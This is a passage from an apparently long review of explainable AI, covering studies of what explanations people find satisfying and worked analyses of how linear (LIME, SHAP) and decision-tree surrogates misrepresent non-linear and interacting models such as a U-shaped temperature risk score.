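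The effect matters for even the simplest explanations of AI decisions. Suppose a system explains that a driver is over the legal limit because he drank six units of alcohol. The explanation has the familiar form of a rule, and the system may have used that rule. A person who remembers that food slows the absorption of alcohol may still find it unconvincing, because it leaves out whether the driver had eaten. Similarly, a nurse would object to a linear model of risk that gave temperature no weight, even if she was comfortable with adding up points.

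### Simplicity, ease and detail

Familiar forms are easy to read, and that ease can make a statement seem true. In a 2000 study, psychologists McGlone and Tofighbakhsh gave people sayings that rhymed, such as "woes unite foes", and reworded versions that didn't, such as "woes unite enemies". People rated the rhyming versions as more accurate, although the meaning was the same.

People are also poor judges of whether they understand something. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and helicopters. Most gave themselves fairly high ratings, then lowered them after trying to write out step by step how the device worked. Someone who reads a short, clear account of an AI decision usually doesn't have to write anything out, so they may stop asking questions before they discover what they haven't understood.

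It is less certain that people who prefer easy explanations also prefer simple ones. Some experiments find that people like explanations with few causes. In a 2007 study, Lombrozo told participants about a patient with two symptoms, who might have one disease that caused both or two diseases that caused one each. Participants tended to prefer the single disease, and they needed considerable evidence that two diseases were more probable before they changed their minds.

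Johnson and colleagues later proposed a reason why this preference for simple explanations sometimes reverses. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation H given evidence E is proportional to P(H) × P(E | H), where P(H) is how likely the explanation was before seeing the evidence and P(E | H) is how well it predicts the evidence. A simple explanation usually has a higher P(H) because it needs fewer things to be true, while a complex one often has a higher P(E | H) because it has more ways of producing what happened. On this account, people treat simplicity as a clue to P(H) and complexity as a clue to P(E | H), so their preference depends on which of the two they are thinking about.

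People often want more detail when an algorithm's decision is being explained. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) repeatedly asked 216 people to choose between two explanations, either of why a customer saw an online advert or of why a bank refused a loan. One explanation in each pair mentioned three features of the customer and the other six. The explanations also differed in format and in how specific the features were, so Ramon and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each difference separately.

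People preferred explanations with six features to those with three in both settings. Given two otherwise similar explanations, an average respondent was estimated to choose the longer one about 66% of the time for adverts and 72% for loans. In a second study of 960 people, on loans alone, the preference held for approved loans of any size and for refused mortgages, but was not significant for refused laptop loans. Respondents chose for a fictional customer, so they had less reason to care than someone like CK, but nothing in the results suggests that shorter explanations are generally better.

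Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, found a limit to how much detail people want in an explanation. They used Consensus, a program that applies logical rules to detect events such as illegal fishing. For each conclusion, they produced explanations of different lengths by leaving out restatements of logical steps, background facts, definitions of the rules, or some combination of these. They showed pairs of explanations to 123 members of the public and five defence experts.

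The members of the public clearly preferred explanations that left out only the logical restatements (average satisfaction rating 6.24) to explanations that left out all three (4.95). But the complete record of the program's reasoning scored no better than the version without the restatements, and 65% of the people who compared the two said the complete one contained nothing extra. Participants dismissed a line in the explanation of a heatwave prediction, which stated that 35 degrees is greater than 24 and 25, as common sense. The experts also complained about repetition.

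Every line that participants dismissed was a real step in the program's reasoning. A computer has to check that 35 is greater than 25, but a person explaining a heatwave would never mention it. People therefore rated an explanation about as highly after Blom and colleagues removed some of the program's steps from it. The omission was harmless here because readers could fill in the missing steps themselves. A linear model with only a few factors may omit steps that nobody could guess, and it may also be too short to satisfy people.

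### Purpose and intention

People explain one another's actions by what they wanted. For example, they say that Mary opened the fridge to get some milk, and few would describe the muscles in her arm instead. Gyevnar and colleagues call explanations that cite a purpose teleological, and those that cite prior causes or how things work mechanistic. They tested whether people also like teleological explanations of a machine.

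First, 54 people watched short animations of traffic and explained the behaviour of a blue car. Each person saw seven of the 14 scenes. The questions were why the car acted as it did to reach its goal, how the scene influenced it, and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated the 986 explanations for quality and for features such as how much each one concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions. Each explanation received five to seven ratings.

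Of the features Gyevnar and colleagues measured, the best predictor of an explanation's quality rating was how much raters thought it concerned goals. Whether it mentioned other road users or traffic laws predicted the rating less well. One explanation, rated 4.8 out of 5, was that the car had acted "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians". Another, rated 2, was only that the zebra crossing had influenced the car a bit.

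These ratings are a weaker test of purpose than they appear, because the same people rated both purpose and quality, and someone who liked an explanation may have given it high marks for everything. The three questions provide a better test, since Gyevnar and colleagues controlled which one each writer answered. Answers to the question about goals scored about the same as answers to the question about influences, and both scored a little higher than answers to the question about changes to the scene. But 73% of the explanations mixed at least two kinds of reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of purpose either. Even when asked only to describe the car's actions, writers used phrases that express purpose, such as "wait to" or "in order to", in 38% of their answers.

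Half the writers believed the car was self-driving, and the other half read only that it was a car. This made no difference to the quality ratings or to how much purpose raters saw in the explanations. In both cases, raters scored quality using statements that described the car as self-driving, so the result is better evidence about how people write explanations than about what they want to read.

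Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, found similar habits when 180 people in Britain wrote the explanations they would expect from a household robot. Kopecka and Such judged that 64% of the explanations attributed mental capacities to the robot when it looked like a machine, and 74% when it looked like a woman. Their definition was broad enough to cover both "The robot wants to look after the user's health" and "The fridge was empty", the latter on the grounds that the robot must have perceived this. The participants wrote what they expected to hear, which may not be what they would find satisfying.

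If people do want purposes, linear models and decision trees are poorly suited to provide them. CK could learn from either which facts had lowered her score, but not that the phone operator wanted to avoid customers who might not pay. Adding an accurate statement of the operator's purpose might well make the explanation more satisfying, but CK still wouldn't know how the assessment turned her data into a score.

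### Sounding like an answer

In his 2019 review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Tim Miller argued that builders of AI systems should learn from how people explain things to each other. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, so a good explanation is contrastive. It is also selective, giving one or two causes out of many, and conversational, taking account of what the listener already knows. Blom and colleagues' participants seem to have expected explanations to account for what they already knew, since they objected to a reminder that 35 is greater than 25.

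An explanation can follow the conventions of conversation but give almost no information. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues reported an experiment in which someone asked to go ahead of people waiting to use a photocopier. With five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when the person gave no reason, and 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when given the placebic (empty) reason "because I have to make copies", which was true of everyone in the queue. With 20 pages to copy, only 24% agreed when given the placebic reason, the same as with no reason, and 42% agreed when the person said they were in a rush.

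Langer and colleagues measured whether people granted a favour, which is quite different from accepting an explanation. Eiband and colleagues tested the idea in AI in 2019, using a prototype that recommended meals. They divided 30 people into groups that saw real explanations, placebic explanations or none, and found that placebic explanations could produce levels of trust similar to real ones. Groups of about ten are too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the larger experiment on Social Security pensions supports the result. Placebic explanations left people just as satisfied in that experiment and taught them nothing measurable. Langer's 20-page condition suggests that people may accept an empty reason when little is at stake but examine it more closely when they have something to lose, as CK did.

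The evidence on contrastive explanations is mixed. Gyevnar and colleagues describe an experiment by Celar and Byrne in which an app judged whether people had drunk too much to drive. Participants were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, such as that a person would have been under the limit after three units, than with causal ones, such as that five units had put the person over it. In a related experiment by Warren and colleagues, people again found counterfactual explanations more satisfying, but they predicted the app's decisions no better with them than with causal ones.

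Ramon and colleagues' respondents had the opposite preference in some settings. For adverts, their estimates imply that an average respondent would choose a ranked list of the features that led to the advert over a counterfactual about 77% of the time, if nothing else differed. Respondents also preferred ranked lists when a bank had approved a loan, but had no significant preference when it had refused one. This makes sense, because someone whose application succeeded has little reason to ask what would have changed the result. CK did have reason to ask, and the Court of Justice suggested a counterfactual explanation in her case.

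A ranked list of features is close to what a linear model provides, so this is some of the better evidence that people like explanations in that form. But Ramon and colleagues point out that the two formats also differed in wording, visual presentation and the use of numerical weights, so people may have liked the graphics rather than the form of the explanation.

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested Miller's recommendations more broadly in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*. They analysed responses from 698 people, each of whom read about one AI decision, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation. Participants then ranked six explanations of it. One gave all the causes. Others compared the person with someone who had received the opposite decision, with their own past, with an imagined version of themselves, or with a similar person who had received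 the same decision.

Contrastive explanations were not the most preferred or the easiest to understand overall. The rankings varied with the setting, the participant and how much mental effort each explanation took. Ahn and colleagues also list earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, contrastive explanations improved decisions in an emotion-recognition task, while in another they did not make people's trust match the AI's reliability.

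In Ahn and colleagues' design, the contrastive explanations were all short, because they mentioned only the facts that differed between the two cases, while the explanation that listed every cause was long. A participant who ranked the long one first may have disliked contrast or may have wanted more information. This problem affects the whole area of research, and none of the experiments described above, including those from 2025, separates resemblance from simplicity. Yang and colleagues came closest, because they measured how well each explanation matched people's own and used only one format. But some of their maps were more diffuse than others and may have been harder to read, and participants only guessed labels, without saying whether an explanation satisfied them.

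In a direct test, researchers would first ask each participant to judge some cases and explain their method. They could then write explanations with the same number of words and the same factors, some following the participant's method and others using a different one. For example, someone who had added up points might receive either a sum or a short series of questions. If resemblance in form matters, people should ask fewer follow-up questions after reading the version that matches their method, even when both versions are equally easy to read and lead to the same answer.

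## Linear regression as a stand-in for a complex model

A linear model gives each factor a number. The sign shows whether the factor counts for or against an outcome, and the size shows how much it counts. The model adds up the weighted factors to reach its prediction. People describe weighing up a decision in much the same way, so a linear model is easy to put into ordinary sentences. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generating Simple, Conservative and Unifying Explanations for Logistic Regression Models* for a logistic regression that rates cars as acceptable or unacceptable. The model converts the weighted total into a probability, and a total above zero means "acceptable".

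In one example from Maruf and colleagues, a car has four seats (+1.48), a medium safety rating (+0.94), a big boot (+0.43) and four doors (+0.19). Its high price (−0.45) and high maintenance costs (−0.29) count against it, and every car starts from −1.67. The total is 0.63, so the model accepts the car. Their program then looks for the smallest set of favourable factors that outweighs everything unfavourable. The seats and safety rating contribute 2.42, slightly more than the 2.41 subtracted by the price, maintenance costs and starting value. The program therefore writes that the car is acceptable mainly because of its seats and safety rating, even though its price is high.

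A factor in a linear model has the same weight whatever the other factors are. In Maruf and colleagues' model, which is itself linear, having two seats instead of four lowers any car's score by 4.24 points, whether the car is cheap or expensive. When a linear model stands in for a more complex one, the surrogate has constant weights, but the complex model may have nothing like them.

### One line for the whole model

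Someone who builds a global linear surrogate queries the target model in the way described earlier, using past applications or made-up ones, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. (The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes essentially the same procedure for car insurance prices.)

The surrogate has the form g(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ. The builder chooses b and the weights w to minimize the sum of the squared differences between g(x) and the target model's output, f(x).

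The usual measure of fidelity is R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)², where f̄ is the target model's average output and the sums run over all inputs.

An R² of 1 means the surrogate matches every output, while an R² of 0 means it does no better than predicting the average output for every case.

The temperature model from the first section gives scores of 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4 as a patient's temperature goes from two degrees below normal to two degrees above. The straight line that best fits those points has a slope of 0 and an R² of 0. It gives every patient a score of 2, so anyone who read the slope would conclude that temperature doesn't matter, although temperature is the only thing the original model uses.

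The slope is zero because it is a weighted average of the changes between neighbouring points, and here the rises and falls cancel. From left to right, the score changes by −3, −1, +1 and +3. With five evenly spaced points, least squares gives the two outer changes a weight of 0.2 each and the two inner ones 0.3 each.

Interactions can produce the same result without any curve. Suppose a model has two switches as inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one is on and 0 otherwise, a rule called exclusive-or. Turning on the first switch raises the output by 1 if the second is off and lowers it by 1 if the second is on. These effects cancel over the four possible inputs, and the same is true of the second switch. The best linear fit therefore has two coefficients of zero, a constant output of ½ and an R² of 0.

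An R² of 0 at least shows the builder that something is wrong. The problem is harder to notice with the alcohol and sedative score, x + y + 3xy. Alcohol adds 1 point for a patient who has taken no sedative and 4 points for one who has. A linear fit to the four combinations gives alcohol a coefficient of 2.5, which is wrong for every patient, yet the fit's R² is 0.85. Many people would consider that a good fit, and there is no agreed threshold for rejecting it.

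In general, a coefficient in a global fit averages an input's effects across the cases in the sample. If the effect is always in the same direction, the coefficient at least has the right sign when the inputs vary independently. If the effect changes direction, because of a non-monotonic relationship or an interaction, positive and negative effects can cancel. The coefficient also depends on the sample. For example, a hospital that fitted the line only to patients with fevers would find a steep positive slope.

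### A line for one case

A local surrogate avoids some of the cancelling because it is fitted only to cases similar to the one being explained. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). In their example, LIME explains a flu diagnosis by listing the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. They thought that lay people might be comfortable with a small number of weighted features, but warned that nobody could follow a linear model with hundreds of them.

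LIME chooses its explanation of a case x by solving

ξ(x) = argmin [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)]

Here f is the target model and g is a candidate from a family of simple models. L measures how badly g matches f near x, πₓ defines what counts as near, and Ω penalizes complexity. "Argmin" means the g that makes the bracketed expression as small as possible, and ξ(x) is that g. For a linear explanation, the procedure is as follows.

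1. Divide the case into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of a photo.
2. Make altered copies by removing parts at random. Each copy z has a matching list z′ with a 1 for every part that is still there and a 0 for every part that is gone.
3. Run each copy through the target model to get f(z).
4. Give each copy the weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
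5. Pick at most K parts and fit their weights by minimising L = Σπₓ(z)(f(z) − g(z′))² over all the copies. The limit K does the job of Ω.
6. Show the user the parts and their weights.

LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished online messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that for one message, the classifier relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. In another test, they trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found over 90% of them on average. But finding the right inputs is easier than describing how the output depends on them. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly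 non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

The temperature model shows why the size of the neighbourhood matters. The table gives straight-line fits for a patient two degrees above normal, with the temperature itself as the input and equal weight on the nearest points.

| Points in the fit | Slope | R² | Predicted score at +2 (true score 4) | Predicted score at −2 (true score 4) |
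|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 4.0 | −8.0 |
| Nearest 3 | 2 | 0.92 | 3.7 | −4.3 |
| Nearest 4 | 1 | 0.56 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| All 5 | 0 | 0.00 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Each slope comes from the same model and patient. LIME's weights have the same effect more gradually. With all five points in the fit, the slope is 2.8 for σ = 1, 1.5 for σ = 2 and 0.06 for σ = 10.

The narrowest fit is the most useful here. It correctly shows that a higher temperature would be worse for this patient, and it correctly gives a slope of −3 for a patient two degrees below normal. But a staff member who saw both explanations would have to work out why one more degree adds three points of risk for one patient and removes three for the other. For a patient at normal temperature, even a fit to the three nearest points gives a slope of 0, although a change in either direction would be harmful.

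A surrogate fitted to a narrow range also applies to very few cases. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) describes a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, fidelity and coverage (how much of the input space it describes). The two-point line is simple and has perfect fidelity, but it covers only one degree. At two degrees below normal, it predicts a risk of −8.

Someone who acts on the predictions of such a line could be harmed. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, study people who change their own data to get a better score from a model, for instance by buying a safer car to lower their insurance premium. They prove that a surrogate is guaranteed not to mislead such people, however much money or effort the changes take, only if it never overstates how much a real improvement would help. The two-point line fails this condition because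 it predicts that cooling the patient by two degrees would reduce the risk by 6, when the true reduction is 4. Vo and colleagues point out that nothing in the design of LIME prevents such overstatement, and the same applies to SHAP, its main rival.

### SHAP as a regression

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) looks quite different from LIME at first. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the team and the model's output as the winnings. They imagine revealing the inputs one at a time and record how much each one changes the expected output. An input's Shapley value is the average change it causes across all possible orders.

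Lundberg and Lee showed that this is also a weighted linear regression. Like LIME, it fits

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₘz′ₘ

where m is the number of inputs, z′ᵢ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is missing, φᵢ is the contribution of input i, and φ₀ is the base value, the output the model would be expected to give if nobody knew any of the inputs. The difference is in how much each subset of inputs counts. SHAP's weight for a subset is

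π(z′) = (m − 1) / [C(m, s) · s · (m − s)]

where s is the number of inputs present and C(m, s) is the number of subsets of that size. LIME gives the most weight to copies that keep nearly everything. SHAP's formula gives high weights at both ends, to subsets with nearly all the inputs and to those with hardly any. When s is 0 or m the weight is infinite, which forces the regression to match those two cases exactly. The contributions therefore always add up to the difference between the base value and the actual output, which LIME doesn't guarantee.

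For the patient who has taken both alcohol and a sedative, the infinite weights fix φ₀ = 0, the score with neither drug, and φ₁ + φ₂ = 5, the score with both. The other two subsets each have a score of 1 and a weight of ½, so the regression minimises ½(1 − φ₁)² + ½(1 − φ₂)². The solution is 2.5 for each drug, the average of the 1 point it adds if it comes first and the 4 points it adds if it comes second. SHAP divides the 3 extra points from the interaction equally between the drugs, and the result doesn't show that they came from an interaction.

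Lundberg and Lee prove that the Shapley value is the only additive method with three properties: the contributions add up to the output, missing inputs have zero contribution, and an input's contribution never falls when a change to the model makes that input matter more. These properties are good reasons to prefer the Shapley value if the explanation has to be a sum, but they aren't evidence that a sum describes the model.

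For the temperature model, the base value is the average score, 2. A patient at +2 has a score of 4, so the only input gets a contribution of 4 − 2 = +2. A patient at −2 also gets +2. Both contributions are correct, and they improve on a slope of 0 because they show that temperature raised the risk. But they don't show either patient whether to warm up or cool down. LIME can have the same problem when it treats a temperature as either present or absent. In a truly linear model with independent inputs, however, an input's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, so anyone who knows which side of the average they are on can work out the direction.

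The Shapley values also depend on what "missing" means. In the exclusive-or model with both switches on, both values are 0 if a missing switch counts as off. If a missing switch is instead equally likely to be on or off, the base value is ½ and each switch gets −¼. With only one switch on, each would get +¼. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the correctness of the regression depends on this choice. The number of subsets also doubles with every input, so 20 inputs give over a million. The paper notes that builders therefore normally use only a small sample of the subsets, which introduces further errors.

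### How accurate and stable local explanations are

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear model if it has enough samples and doesn't first sort numbers into intervals. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) found that LIME's coefficients are roughly proportional to the model's partial derivatives, which are its slopes in each input at the case being explained. But the size of the coefficients also depends on the kernel width in a complicated way, and the paper advises against taking the values too seriously.

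*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that changing the width can also turn a coefficient from positive to negative, and that all the coefficients vanish when the width is very small. *s-LIME* (2022) reports that, for a random forest trained on wine data, a width of 0.1 gave coefficients of zero, and going from 0.75 to 100 changed which features ranked highest.

Papers give conflicting advice on choosing the width. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends large widths, to avoid the range where coefficients vanish or behave erratically. But at a large width every sample has nearly the same weight, so the explanation is no longer local. *Green LIME* (2025) recommends small widths for highly non-linear models, but says that choosing one is difficult, if not impossible, without knowing the model's shape. That limits the advice, because someone who already knew the shape would have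 little need for LIME.

Part of the problem is how LIME samples. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, pointed out that for tabular data it samples from the whole range and only then gives distant points less weight. They trained a random forest to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then used LIME to explain three predictions in different places. LIME's three lines had similar slopes, although the real boundaries nearby ran in different directions, so each local explanation was in effect partly global. On a credit dataset, LIME's average agreement with the model near each case was 0.67, where 1 is perfect, and a narrower kernel raised it only to 0.70. Sampling around the nearest point where the model's decision changed raised it to 0.85, still with a simple surrogate.

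More recent measurements also show that LIME can fit poorly at its default width. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) compared three methods on five datasets and three kinds of target model, measuring the typical gap (the root mean square error) between the surrogate's probabilities and the target model's. LIME's default width is ¾√n, where n is the number of inputs, which they write "cannot be regarded as truly local". For a neural network trained on credit data, LIME's error was 0.03 at a width of 0.1 and 0.65 at the default. The default result is worse than always predicting 0.5, which can't give an error above 0.5 because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

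The other two methods sampled directly from the neighbourhood. LEMON, which still used a linear surrogate, had an error of 0.32 at the default width. Shrestha and colleagues' own method, which replaced the straight line with one that can bend, reached 0.31, so nearly all of the improvement in this case came from better sampling. Averaged over all the tests, though, the bending surrogate's error was 32% below LEMON's. The comparison probably favours the newer methods somewhat, because the test points came from the same kind of distribution as their training samples. Small errors at narrow widths can also mislead, because a model's output hardly changes over a tiny area and even a flat line will fit it closely. Widening the neighbourhood can also reduce the error. For one simple classifier of liver patients, LIME's error fell from 0.45 at a width of 0.3 to 0.03 at the default.

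Many papers also report that LIME gives different explanations when run twice on the same case, because it draws new random samples each time. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, lists this instability among five recurring problems and adds that the person given the explanation can't tell whether it comes from the explanation method or from the model. But in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), LIME's explanations of a system that detects faults in energy equipment were very consistent. Its explanations of a neural network that predicted energy use varied more for cases near the boundaries between building types, and LIME fitted that network poorly.

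High stability doesn't show that the local line works well, though the same paper treats it as a sign that it does. The flat line through all five temperatures comes out the same every time, yet its R² is 0. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures fidelity and stability separately, along with regularity, which is whether similar cases get similar explanations. A builder who reports only one of these hasn't shown how the explanations do on the other two.

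Local explanations can pick out the wrong inputs. *Regional Explanations* (2026) tested LIME and local Shapley values on a model that follows different rules in different regions, and both struggled to find the inputs that mattered in the region around the case. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that LIME can give weight to suppressor variables, which have no relation to the outcome but help a model cancel out noise in another input. Hoffman's cue with a weight of −0.57 was a suppressor variable. If the target model uses such a variable, LIME should list it, but a reader could easily mistake it for a reason for the outcome.

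### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to use distance from normal temperature as the input, as the nurse does. The best straight line then has a slope of about 2.1 and an R² of 0.92, and the explanation is still a single number. But someone has to know in advance that temperature has a safe middle value, and make a similar decision about every other input.

A builder who doesn't know where the turning point is can add terms to the regression. Adding d² makes it fit the temperature model perfectly, and adding the product xy does the same for the exclusive-or model, which equals x + y − 2xy when x and y are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". But the coefficients can no longer be read as separate reasons. A reader could take the coefficient of 1 on x as a reason to turn on the first switch, but that is true only while the second is off. There are also many possible terms, since twenty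 inputs have 190 pairs, not counting groups of three.

A generalised additive model, or GAM, replaces each weight with a curve:

g(x) = b + s₁(x₁) + … + sₖ(xₖ)

The curve sᵢ can have any shape, so a GAM can reproduce the temperature model exactly with a U-shaped curve. The explainee still adds up separate contributions but has to read each one from a graph. Räz argues in *ML interpretability* that GAMs keep some of the interpretability of linear models, and so do multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which build curves from straight pieces.

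No GAM can represent exclusive-or, however flexible its curves. A GAM adds a separate contribution from each switch, so its output with both switches off plus its output with both on must equal the sum of its two outputs with one switch on. Both totals contain the same four contributions. For exclusive-or, the first total is 0 and the second is 2. The best a GAM can do is output ½ every time, like the straight line.

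Shrestha and colleagues used MARS, which fits lines that can bend, as their surrogate and included some interactions between features. They write that it is about as interpretable as linear regression, but they measured only its error and did not test it on people. Their method also combines the pieces into one contribution for each feature or combination of features. Users who see only those totals won't see the bends that made the surrogate more accurate.

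Monotonic constraints instead make the surrogate more familiar. They prevent its output from falling as an input rises, which matches people's expectation of steady trends. The best such curve for the temperature model gives a score of 1.5 to every patient from two degrees below normal to one degree above, and 4 to the patient two degrees above. Its R² is 0.36, better than the straight line's, but it gives a dangerously cold patient the same score as a healthy one. The constraint does no harm if the input is distance from normal temperature.

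Interactions are harder to handle with a single sum. One option is to split the cases into groups first and fit a simple model to each. *Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models* (Loibl) examines tree-based surrogates that can do this. If the exclusive-or cases are split by the first switch, a straight line fits each half perfectly, with a slope of +1 when that switch is off and −1 when it is on. The explainee then has to check which group a case belongs to before weighing anything, as in a decision tree.

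## Decision trees as a stand-in for a complex model

In a decision tree, each answer determines which question comes next. A builder can explain a decision by listing the answers that led to it. For example, CK might have read that the model rated her a poor risk because she had moved in the past year and had no credit card. Each answer is a condition, and *ReasonX* treats the whole path as a conjunction, a rule that applies only if every condition holds. People state rules in much the same way, and following one requires no arithmetic.

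The order of the conditions matters, unlike the order of the factors in a sum. A condition near the bottom of a tree applies only to cases with particular results for the conditions above it, which is how a tree represents an interaction. The alcohol and sedative score needs only four leaves, the end points that give the tree's output: 0 for neither drug, 1 for alcohol alone, 1 for the sedative alone and 5 for both. But a path doesn't show how much each condition contributed or how close the case was to a threshold. If the condition is earning less than €20,000, someone who earns €19,990 gets the same explanation as someone who earns €5,000.

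### Extracting a tree from a target model

The usual procedure has six steps.

1. Generate inputs. The builder can start with the records used to train the target model and make up more cases like them.
2. Run every input through the target model and record its outputs.
3. Try every available question, such as whether the temperature is above a certain value, and choose the one that makes the outputs within each of the two resulting groups most alike. For numerical outputs, this means minimising Σ(f(x) − f̄₁)² + Σ(f(x) − f̄₂)², where f̄₁ and f̄₂ are the average outputs of the two groups and each sum runs over one group. For categories, a common measure is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σp², where the p's are the shares of the group in each category. It is 0 when the whole group is in one category.
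4. Repeat step 3 within each group, and stop when the outputs in a group are nearly all the same or the tree reaches a size limit.
5. Prune the tree by removing branches that improve the fit too little to justify their size. One way is to add a fixed penalty for each leaf to the total error and keep the tree with the lowest sum.
6. Measure fidelity on inputs that played no part in building the tree.

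The procedure is greedy, because it chooses each question for its immediate benefit and ignores the questions that might follow.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, applied this idea to neural networks in the mid-1990s with a program called TREPAN. They wanted to fix a weakness of ordinary tree learning, which runs out of data as the tree grows. If 1,000 records split evenly at every question, only about 60 are left in each group after four questions. TREPAN can generate as many new cases as it needs that meet the conditions on the path so far, and use the network to label them. It considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. It draws each feature's value separately, though, so some generated cases may combine values that never occur together in real life.

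TREPAN also decides where to add the next question by calculating, for each unfinished node,

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the share of cases that arrive at node n and fidelity(n) is how often the tree already agrees with the network there. A node that receives 40% of cases and is right about 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives 10% and is right about half scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

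The tree's questions can combine several conditions, such as whether at least two of three symptoms are present. This keeps the tree small, but the reader has to count, much like the magistrate who gave one point for each "yes".

TREPAN's trees agreed with the networks on 86% to 96% of test cases across four datasets. For recognising protein-coding regions in DNA, its trees averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5, a standard program that learned directly from the data. Craven and Shavlik had limited TREPAN's trees to 15 questions to keep them readable. They used size as a measure of comprehensibility, which was hard to measure directly.

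Two decades later, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) presented a similar method with a better model of the inputs. The method fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training data, which can preserve some relationships between features, and samples new cases directly from the part of the range that each node covers. In 12 comparisons, its trees always had higher fidelity than those of CART, the best-known greedy algorithm, although the advantage was often small.

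One of their trees explained a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. Younger patients usually had a lower predicted risk, but among patients under 48 with high cholesterol the forest gave younger patients a higher one. The tree showed this by asking about age twice. It also showed that, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, unrelated diagnoses such as a fungal nail infection lowered the predicted risk. A physician suggested that these patients had seen a doctor recently and might have received advice on preventing diabetes. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern was present in the forest, and found that none of the features in that part of the tree ranked among the forest's 40 most influential. An overall ranking of features would therefore have missed it. (The forest itself was a poor predictor of actual diabetes.)

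### The temperature model and its opposite

The five risk scores in the temperature model (4, 1, 0, 1 and 4) average 2, and their squared differences from that average add up to 14. The best first question separates one of the extreme patients from the other four. If it separates the patient at +2, the tree predicts 4 for that patient and 1.5, the average of the remaining scores, for the others. The squared error falls from 14 to 9, so R² is 1 − 9/14, or about 0.36. This tree is the same function as the best rising curve in the previous section and has the same fault.

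A second question separates the patient at −2. The three patients in the middle now get a score of ⅔, the squared error falls to ⅔, and R² rises to about 0.95. The tree predicts a high risk for anyone more than 1.5 degrees from normal in either direction, and a low risk for everyone else. It reproduces the reversal that the straight line missed. It is also more useful to the cold patient than a SHAP value of +2, because the condition "more than 1.5 degrees below normal" shows which way the temperature needs to change.

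The example also shows why pruning a finished tree can work better than stopping early. The first question reduces the squared error by 5, and the second reduces it by 8⅓. A builder who accepted only questions that reduced the error by at least 6 would reject the first and never reach the second. Growing the full tree first, then adding a penalty of 6 per leaf to the squared error, would keep all three leaves, because their total of 18⅔ is lower than 20 for one leaf or 21 for two.

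Trees do worse when the target is a straight line. Suppose another model returns the deviation itself, so the same five patients score −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A linear surrogate fits these scores perfectly with one weight. The table shows the best R² a tree can reach on each target.

| Leaves | Temperature model (d²) | Straight-line model (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
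| 4 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *Linear surrogate* | *0.00* | *1.00* |

With five leaves, the tree has memorised the five patients. If temperatures were spread evenly over a continuous range, a tree that split the range into k equal intervals would approximate the straight-line model with an R² of 1 − 1/k², so ten leaves would give 0.99 and no number would give exactly 1. A patient's score would stay the same as their temperature rose within an interval, then jump when a tiny further rise took it into the next.

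Trees can perform badly as local surrogates, perhaps because many models are close to a straight line over a small enough range. On a diabetes dataset, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* reports an R² of 0.89 for linear surrogates fitted around individual cases and 0.56 for ordinary greedy trees. A neural network with a tree-like structure reached 0.92, but it may be harder for a person to read.

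### Greedy and optimal trees

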